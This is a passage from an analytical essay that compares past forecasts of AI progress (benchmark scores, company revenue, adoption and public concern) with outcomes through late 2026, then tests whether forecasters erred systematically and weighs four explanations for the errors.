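| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench 88% | 80.9% | Over by 7 points | Tests |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Cybench 62% | 82% | Under by 20 points | Tests |
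| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld 60% | 72.6% | Under by 13 points | Tests |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath 40% | 40.7% | Under by 1 point | Tests |
| Jan 2025 | Hassabis | Millennium problem within 18 months | Sept 2026, by OpenAI | Over by 2 months | Tests |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Over by 11 points | Tests |
| May 2025 | Epoch AI researcher | FrontierMath above 50% in 2025 | 40.7% | Over by at least 9 points | Tests |
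| Mid-2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath 31% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Under by 10 points | Tests |
| Mid-2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath 75% by end of 2030 | 87% in June 2026 | Under by at least 12 points | Tests |
| July 2025 | Manifold traders | Olympiad gold that month | Gold | Under; 45% | Tests |
| July 2025 | Epoch AI | Language model solves olympiad problem 3 or 6 | Solved problem 3 | Under; 5% | Tests |
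| Aug–Sept 2025 | LEAP experts | Millennium problem in about 2038 | Sept 2026 | Under; wait ratio 0.08 | Tests |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) 14% in 2026 | At least 33% | Under by at least 19 points | Tests |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon of 24 hours | About 40 hours | Under; wait ratio 0.4 | Tests |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra | ECI of 169 | 174 | Under; wait ratio 0.8 | Tests |
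| Jan 2026 | Cotra | AI writes a top mathematics paper | Navier–Stokes proof | Under; about 20% | Tests |
| Spring 2026 | Metaculus | ARC-AGI-2 at 91.4% | 95.8% | Under by 4 points | Tests |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Under, almost certainly | Tests |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann proof in the 2040s | Nov 2026 | Under; wait ratio at most 0.03 | Tests |
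| Undated | Doubleword | Open model at the frontier by Dec 3, 2026 | Some months behind | Over | Tests |
| Dec 2024 | Cotra | Three companies' revenue $17 billion | $30.4 billion | Under by 44% | Money |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Three companies' revenue $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Under by 47% | Money |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI revenue $18 billion | About $20 billion | Under by 10% | Money |
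| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | $500 billion AI company in June 2025 | Oct 2025 | Over by 4 months | Money |
| Oct 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Hydrogen at $4.50 a kilogram | $7.50 | Over | Use |
| Oct 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide captured | 10,000 | Over, 32-fold | Use |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI's speed-up of research in 2025 | 17% of forecast | Over | Use |
| July 2025 | Musk | Robotaxis for half the US population | Two areas | Over | Use |
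| 2025 | Laboratory trial forecasters | 27% of AI group finish | 5.2% | Over by 22 points | Use |
| 2026 | Greenblatt | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times | Under | Use |
| Aug 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November | About 1.7 times | Under; below 4% | Use |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo | Surge of AI propaganda by 2026 | Smaller surge | Over | Public |
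| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 2% name technology as top problem | 0.6% | Over, threefold | Public |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | OpenAI raises its weapons rating | Raised | Under; 30% | Public |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Public concern about AI | Lower | Over | Public |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | China merges its AI projects in 2026 | No sign of it | Over | Public |

Of the 44 entries, 28 are under and 16 are over.

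| Kind | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 22 | 6 |
| Money | 3 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 5 |
| Public | 1 | 4 |

These counts fit the idea that forecast error depends on the kind of question. But the choice of cases could produce the same pattern, because writers notice tests that AI passes early and executives' promises that fail.

### Complete sets of questions

Complete sets of questions, chosen in advance, avoid this bias. The closest examples are the XPT's AI questions, the AI Digest survey and LEAP.

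The Forecasting Research Institute has reported results for four of the XPT's AI questions: the olympiad and three benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress on all four. The tournament also had questions about AI spending and computing prices. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median superforecaster expected developers to spend $35 million on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that a developer had spent more than that by 2023. The price of computing had also fallen further than superforecasters expected for 2024, although this comparison is less exact because participants forecast the retail price of chips at launch, and large buyers pay less.

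That makes six underpredictions out of six. Participants also forecast how efficiently developers would train image-recognition models, but neither source gives the 2024 result.

In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven numerical forecasts were too low and two were too high. Respondents also gave probabilities for increases in OpenAI's risk ratings, which can't be classed as too low or too high in the same way. They considered two of the three increases that occurred more likely than not.

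LEAP does not seem to have an overall accuracy report, but early checks by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% time horizon were too low.

These early checks can only find forecasts that were too low. A model can beat a forecast of the best score by December at any time during the year, but we can't tell whether the forecast was too high until the year ends. FrontierMath gives a fairer check because its first deadline has passed. The median expert's forecast implied that models would close 15% of the gap to a perfect score by the end of 2025, and they closed 27%.

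### A sign test

A sign test checks whether errors lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. If a group's medians are unbiased, each result is equally likely to fall above or below the median, like a coin toss. For the AI Digest survey, the chance of at least five underpredictions among seven questions is

(21 + 7 + 1) ÷ 2⁷ = 29 ÷ 128, or about 23%

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get five, six or seven underpredictions. Even if respondents had no bias, at least five of the seven forecasts would be too low nearly a quarter of the time. Two of the five underpredictions were tiny, at 0.03 on RE-Bench and 0.7 points on FrontierMath. Without them the count is three out of five, and the chance of getting at least three without bias is 50%.

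But the test could easily miss a real bias. With seven questions, all seven results must fall on the same side to bring the chance below 5%. If respondents underpredicted 80% of the time, that would happen in only 21% of surveys (0.8⁷). More respondents would not help much, because each question had only one result, even though between 317 and 380 people answered it.

If each XPT forecast were as likely to be too low as too high, independently of the others, the chance of all six being too low would be 1 ÷ 2⁶, or 1.6%. If the image-recognition forecast proved to be too high, the chance of at least six out of seven being too low would be 6.3%. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that forecasters in 2022 expected too little progress.

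Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they are not. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. One better model can raise all five. A common approximation for the number of independent questions is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors on the five benchmark questions have an average correlation of 0.5, those questions count as about 1.7 independent ones, or 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5). If the errors on revenue and public concern are independent of those and of each other, the survey has about 3.7 independent questions instead of seven. The true correlation between the benchmark errors is unknown, but it is less than 1 because the SWE-bench forecast missed in the opposite direction from the Cybench forecast.

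The correction matters more for the XPT. The underpredictions on the four ability questions share a cause, and those on the two computing questions may share another. If there were only two independent surprises, the chance that both would be underpredictions is one in four, compared with 1.6% for six.

### Did later forecasts do better?

The share of underpredictions fell from six out of six in 2022 to five out of seven in the AI Digest survey. The drop would be consistent with forecasters catching up, but it could also be due to chance. If the two overpredictions were distributed at random among the 13 questions, the chance that both would be in the AI Digest survey is (7 ÷ 13) × (6 ÷ 12), or 27%. The two groups of forecasters also differed in outlook and in how far ahead they were looking.

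Forecasts from 2025 don't continue the improvement. AI Digest respondents forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% about a year before the deadline. LEAP's experts forecast 31% with about half a year left, and were further off. However, LEAP's experts started from a lower score and expected a faster monthly rise than the AI Digest respondents, whose closer forecast was partly luck.

The table can give a rough count for test questions, leaving out Doubleword's undated forecast.

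| Forecast made | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 to January 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Rest of 2025 | 6 | 2 |
| 2026 | 6 | 0 |

The overpredictions come from a narrow period, and mostly from people who expected fast progress. The six out of six for 2026 is the least reliable count, because some of these forecasts have deadlines at the end of December or later, so they could not yet have proved too high. Some forecasts from 2026 were also close. Cotra's ECI forecast was five points too low, and the Metaculus forecast for ARC-AGI-2 was about four points too low. Nothing in the counts suggests that underprediction on tests has ended, but some forecasters may now typically underpredict by less.

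Long-range expectations have changed much more. Hadshar reports that the XPT's median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2047. The XPT's definition of AGI covers human labour in general, while LEAP's leaves out physical work, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, superforecasters appear to have learned a great deal about AI since 2022, though their forecast of time horizons in the same 2026 survey was too low.

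Some overpredictions have also shrunk because AI progress sped up after the forecasters made them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress, relative to the pace in *AI 2027*, from about 65% to a preliminary 75%. The scenario itself hadn't changed, so the increase can't be evidence that the forecasters had learned to forecast better.

The State of AI Report provides another complete set of graded predictions, since it grades every prediction in its yearly lists. Counting partly correct predictions as half, it scored 61% for predictions made in 2022, 60% for 2023, 60% for 2024 and 45% for 2025. The scores show no improvement, but each year has only nine or ten predictions and the report grades itself. The scores measure accuracy but are weak evidence about underprediction, because a miss can also mean that an event came late or never happened.

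### Does the length of the forecast matter?

In the table, longer-range forecasts have lower wait ratios. The XPT's superforecasters expected to wait 12.7 years for olympiad gold, and their forecast has a ratio of 0.21. Cotra's forecasts covered less than a year and have ratios of 0.4 and 0.8.

Part of this difference is unavoidable. Only about 4.1 years have passed since the XPT forecasts, so if a milestone that superforecasters expected after 12.7 years has already arrived, its ratio must be below 4.1 ÷ 12.7, or 0.32. Any milestones on course to arrive in 2040 are missing from the count. By contrast, a one-year forecast from January 2026 can already have a ratio of 0.9.

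Forecasts of a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they resolve on that date whatever happens. They give weaker evidence that the length of the forecast period matters. The XPT's forecasts of benchmark scores about two years ahead were too low, while AI Digest's one-year forecasts were closer. A shorter period makes large errors less likely, but LEAP's half-year forecast of FrontierMath was still too low.

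A forecast can also miss because its window is too short. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The report graded this as a miss in 2024 and says that events later overtook the prediction. Over a longer period, the same event would have counted in the forecast's favour. XPT superforecasters, by contrast, had put the cost of the largest training run far too low. The two forecasts erred in opposite directions, and neither the date nor the subject explains why.

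### Does the kind of question matter?

The difference may instead depend on who made the forecast. Todd suggests that if company leaders said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to 18 months, a wait ratio of 1 to 3. Superforecasters predicted dates that were too late. If company leaders mostly make promises about products and superforecasters mostly answer questions about benchmarks, the kind of question will seem to affect accuracy even if only the choice of forecaster does.

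Two of the complete sets can separate these explanations because the same people answered different kinds of question at the same time. XPT participants underpredicted all six AI quantities with known results and overpredicted progress on hydrogen and carbon capture. AI Digest respondents forecast about half the revenue AI companies earned and about three times the actual level of public concern. A general tendency to expect slow or fast progress cannot produce errors in opposite directions. The kind of question therefore makes some difference, although the hydrogen and carbon capture results are evidence about physical technology, not AI.

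The differences between kinds are less clear than the counts suggest. Test forecasts were usually too low, but the AI Digest survey, *AI 2027* and Cotra all forecast higher SWE-bench scores than models reached. These three forecasts were not independent, since they were made within about five months of one another and drew on similar evidence. Cotra was also too high on most of the other benchmarks, and the Epoch AI researcher was too high on FrontierMath after o3's release.

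Forecasts about money are harder to fit into the idea that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects. All three revenue forecasts were too low, but *AI 2027* set too early a date for a $500 billion valuation, and the Metaculus crowd in the 2019–2023 tournament may also have overestimated technology companies' market value. If the kind of question determined the direction of error, forecasts about money should all have missed in the same direction. Revenue and market value may belong in separate categories.

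Forecasts about use were too high in five cases and too low in two, but this is a small sample. Two of the five overpredictions concern climate technology, and one is a company target from Musk. Both underpredictions concern how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters had overpredicted in 2025. The classification also depends on judgment. The hydrogen forecast could count as a price forecast, which would change the tally for money to three too low and two too high, and the tally for use to two too low and four too high.

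LEAP should eventually provide better evidence about how much people use AI. LEAP's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to AIgazine. Until such forecasts resolve, LEAP can't show whether the people who underpredicted benchmark scores overpredicted the spread of AI at work.

Forecasters overpredicted most clearly on public opinion, but the evidence is narrow here too. The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both forecast more public concern than there was, and the AI Futures Project helped produce both. Cotra also overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem. On Planned Obsolescence, she forecast 2% again, this time for December 2026 and starting from 1%, and that forecast is still open. OpenAI's weapons rating was an exception.

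Other records, including Nardo's review of the 2021 essay, provide weak evidence that forecast accuracy differs by subject. Across its predictions from 2018 to 2024, the State of AI Report scored 63% on research but 38% on both geopolitics and investment, with only four predictions in each of those two categories. Its highest score was 75% on industry, which includes adoption and products, so forecasts about use aren't always the least reliable.

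### Raising every forecast by half

Someone who read the XPT results in 2022 might have decided to expect more progress from AI on every question. The AI Digest survey can test that decision. A simple rule is to raise each forecast gain by half:

corrected forecast = starting value + 1.5 × (forecast − starting value)

Respondents expected the Cybench score to rise 27 points, from 35% to 62%. The rule raises that gain to 40.5 points and the forecast to 75.5%, much closer to the actual 82%. The table applies the rule to all seven numerical questions, and for SWE-bench and FrontierMath it uses the scores after o3's announcement.

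| Question | Starting value | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Actual result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 75.5% | 82% | Better |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 77.8% | 72.6% | Better |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $21.7 billion | $30.4 billion | Better |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.35 | 1.13 | Worse |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 96.2% | 80.9% | Worse |
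| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 48% | 40.7% | Worse |
| Public concern | 0.4% | 2% | 2.8% | 0.6% | Worse |

Three forecasts improve and four get worse. The OSWorld forecast goes from too low to too high, but its error is smaller. Using the older starting scores does not fix the rule. The corrected SWE-bench forecast would be an impossible 104.5% starting from 55%, and the FrontierMath forecast would be 59% starting from 2%.

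Dividing each actual gain by the forecast gain gives the multiplier that would have made that forecast exactly right, but the size of this correction is not the main problem.

| Question | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.3 |
| Cybench | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench | 1.06 |
| FrontierMath | 1.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.56 |
| Public concern | 0.14 |

The median multiplier is 1.06, which is almost no correction. Raising every predicted gain by a tenth would have improved four forecasts and worsened three, but it would have barely changed the large errors.

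Applying the rule only to benchmarks would not have worked well either. Raising the five benchmark gains by half improves two forecasts and worsens three, because the multipliers range from 0.56 to 1.7. A forecaster would have needed to know in advance that hacking scores would rise faster than expected and programming scores more slowly.

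## Why the errors differ

Uneven progress doesn't cause forecasting errors by itself. If AI improves quickly at mathematics and slowly at laboratory work, a forecaster who knows this can predict both correctly. An explanation of the errors therefore has to cover both what AI did and what forecasters missed.

Four explanations each fit part of the record. Developers can train AI most effectively on tasks whose results a computer can check. Forecasters extended the wrong trend or didn't extend one at all. People adopt new technology slowly. Finally, people write and settle questions about tests differently from questions about the wider world.

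### Training on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works only if the developer has a quick way to recognise success. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Someone who assumes AI has one general level of ability would expect too little progress in mathematics and too much on work that depends on judgment.

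In one judgment test in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while Faisal reports that every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset METR (2026) had used to test Opus 5.5 in September. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) explain in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* how they built it. Each item pairs a short position with a critique. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including strength, correctness and overall quality.

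In one position, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0 to 0.05, since the premise only reports what someone believes. The weak point is the second premise, because anyone who calls all her beliefs true has accepted her moral views. Claude Opus 4 missed this and rated the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

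The current version has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, according to Epoch AI. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts disagree with one another, so the estimated ceiling is about 85.

Cooper and colleagues found that models that were stronger in general scored higher, but that letting a model reason at length didn't usually help. This fits the idea that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over poorly to judging an argument, although they tested only models from 2025. They added some critiques to the dataset because their best AI judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder for AI than a random set of arguments would be. But the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising their style.

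Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor said a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR has few judgment tasks, so the results show a gap between models and people but not how quickly it is closing.

Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, which fits the checkability explanation well. Figures that OpenAI published in November fit it less well. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research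 tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A developer can usually test such code by running it, so the agents should have done well on these tasks if checkability were all that mattered.

Forecasters who expected fast progress on tasks with easily checked answers also sometimes overestimated it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that programming problems suited reasoning models, and their SWE-bench forecasts were too high. On RE-Bench, where the result was 1.13, those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to cite fast feedback and the strengths of reasoning models. Forecasters have reason to expect fast progress on a task that developers can train on, but they can't predict a specific score from that alone.

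If this explanation is right, scores on tests of judgment should keep trailing scores in mathematics and coding, and progress should slow once the special training becomes expensive. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and similarly predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November, as a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). However, a trend line fitted to several years of data would barely show a slowdown that began in the last few months.

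### Extending the wrong trend, or none

Forecasters may also have missed the differences between subjects because they paid too little attention to past data. This would help explain why the XPT's individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assume no change or a continued trend. They were still good forecasters compared with the public, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that a sample of educated members of the public scored only about as well as an XPT participant at the third percentile.

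But the rules also gained from the tournament's many questions about slow-changing quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen. Their advantage on unlikely events comes from the scoring. A common way to score a probability is

penalty = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance, and none of them happens. The penalty is 0.0025 each time. The no-change rule in effect gives each event 0% and has no penalty at all, so it wins on all 20 questions. Yet even if 5% was exactly right, there was a 36% chance that none of the events would happen (0.95²⁰).

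AI benchmark scores change too fast for a forecast of no change to be accurate. On six of the seven numerical questions in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than the starting value was. The exception was public concern about technology, which barely changed.

People who ignore trends will tend to guess too low where growth is steep, as on Cybench, and too high where little is changing, as with public concern. Epoch AI's analysis of the survey suggests that respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The reasons people gave for their RE-Bench forecasts also support this explanation. Respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that includes the result, relied more than others on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning.

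But a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend, and the right choice may be obvious only afterwards. Cotra gave too much weight to the slower long-run trend in time horizons, while for hacking even AISI's faster trend was too slow. The explanation can't be tested if any trend that turns out to fit counts as the one forecasters should have used.

For some milestones the historical record is actively misleading. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years before LEAP's survey. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, then

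chance of at least one solution in t years = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 25)

For a forecast made in early September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. LEAP's median expert gave 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, but a forecaster who followed the historical record would still have given probabilities that were much too low. The superforecaster Dan Mayland pointed out that the problems are about a century old on average, much older than the prize, so the true historical rate is even slower.

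LEAP could test this explanation by showing a recent trend line to a random half of its panel before asking for forecasts. If neglect of trends is the problem, that half should forecast benchmarks more accurately, and its remaining errors should be largest where a trend speeds up or slows down. If both halves do equally badly, the errors have another cause.

### Slow adoption

A model can pass a test on the day of its release, but regulation, cost and habit can delay its use for years. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges more slowly.

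In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland applied this idea to a LEAP question about what share of US ride-hailing trips would use cars that need no human driver, at least within set areas or conditions. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. Mayland assumed it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year.

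Mayland thought the experts had given too little weight to physical and regulatory barriers, since companies must expand city by city and deal with new rules each time. The forecast could be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned many existing cars into robotaxis at once, or too high if an accident led to a backlash. A single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure to about 8.6%.

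The 2027 result will show whose forecast was more accurate, but it may not show why. Mayland's forecast also simply extends a trend, and past growth already reflects the difficulty of getting permits. Someone who had never thought about regulation could have reached 2.2% by doubling the share three times.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has made a similar point about AI in general. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, he wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict." Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports this but sees revenue, one measure of usefulness, as a possible counterexample, since even respondents who expected very fast progress forecast far too little of it.

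Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers may pay for tools that help little and a few heavy users can raise it a great deal. Inside OpenAI, some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, according to Udinmwen, and few other employers would pay that much. Still, revenue has grown too much to support the claim that adoption is slow in general. Delays are more plausible where companies need permits or new buildings than where a programmer needs only a subscription.

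Adoption also can't explain why forecasters overestimated AI's help to beginners in the laboratory trial. The AI group already had the leading models and a lesson in using them, so neither cost nor access limited their use of AI.

If the battery comparison is right and people have yet to use much of what existing models can do, use should keep growing for years even if the models stop improving. If use instead levels off soon after progress does, the main obstacle was probably that the models lacked abilities people needed.

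### How people choose and settle questions

Most benchmarks exist because someone expected AI to start solving them soon. METR said in January 2026 that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. Scores on a new benchmark like this start low and are likely to rise quickly, so a forecaster who treats the low score as a sign of lasting difficulty will guess too low. Questions about public opinion or carbon capture aren't chosen for their likelihood of rapid change.

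Forecast errors also depend on the type of task. METR reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. If horizons double every seven months, that gap equals about three to four years of progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. One forecaster could look too cautious and another too bold just because they were asked about different tasks.

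Developers can also train for a test once they know what is in it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original time horizons relied heavily on HCAST, a collection with published descriptions of what each task involves. Few of the tasks took people between two and four hours, and most of those came from hacking contests, so a developer could have inflated a model's horizon by training on such contests. This does not show that any developer did so. METR has since added many more tasks.

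Loosely defined targets produce the opposite error. A question about the best score on a test resolves as soon as any model reaches the threshold, but someone can deny that AI is smarter than any human as long as a single exception remains. Mayland warns that if a question is poorly defined, 100 people may forecast 100 different questions.

Appointing a judge doesn't fully settle whether a milestone has been reached. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The answer will depend partly on his idea of AGI. Even precise tests leave some room for dispute, because scores can depend on the harness, as they did on ARC-AGI.

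All this makes comparisons between tests and broad claims unreliable, but forecasters usually knew the rules before they answered. They could have allowed for how developers choose benchmarks or train for them. The explanation also does not apply well to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the problem dates from 1859 and was not chosen because AI was close to solving it. It does not explain the low revenue forecasts either.

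If the choice of measure is a major cause of the errors, forecasts should underestimate scores less often on tests made from a random sample of real work. Scores should also be lower on tests that developers could not prepare for.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Forecasters' poor use of trends can coexist with any of the other explanations, because the others describe AI and the world around it. Training on checkable tasks and the choice of measures are harder to tell apart, because a task that a program can grade is easy both to train on and to turn into a benchmark.

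Work inside AI companies is a useful test of slow adoption as an explanation, because their staff have the best models, large budgets and every reason to use AI. If AI does much worse on their ordinary work than on benchmarks, regulation and habit can't be the main reason. Naam's comparison shows such a gap. By Faisal's account, it puts 80% task horizons at only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a program can mark.

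Naam's critics raised the problem of impossible tasks. If a tenth of the tasks employees request were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers normally remove such tasks. The gap is therefore evidence that slow adoption is not the whole explanation, but its size is uncertain.

LMCA could help separate the effect of training on checkable answers from the effect of the choice of measures. The dataset is not public, but Redwood Research, which maintains it, gives access on request. Developers could train models on expert ratings like these, then test them on new arguments by different writers. If scores quickly approached the experts' ceiling, the earlier weakness would have come mainly from a lack of suitable training data. If models improved on the training arguments but not on the new ones, judgment would be harder to train than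 mathematics, even with a clear target.

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This forecast is a larger test of the idea that progress remains much slower where nobody can check the answer quickly, because such a system would have to choose research directions well. An AI company could also use it without waiting for regulators or customers. If the system arrived on time, that would count against the idea. If it failed to arrive while time horizons on checkable tasks kept doubling every few months, that would strongly support the idea, unless companies or governments had deliberately slowed development.
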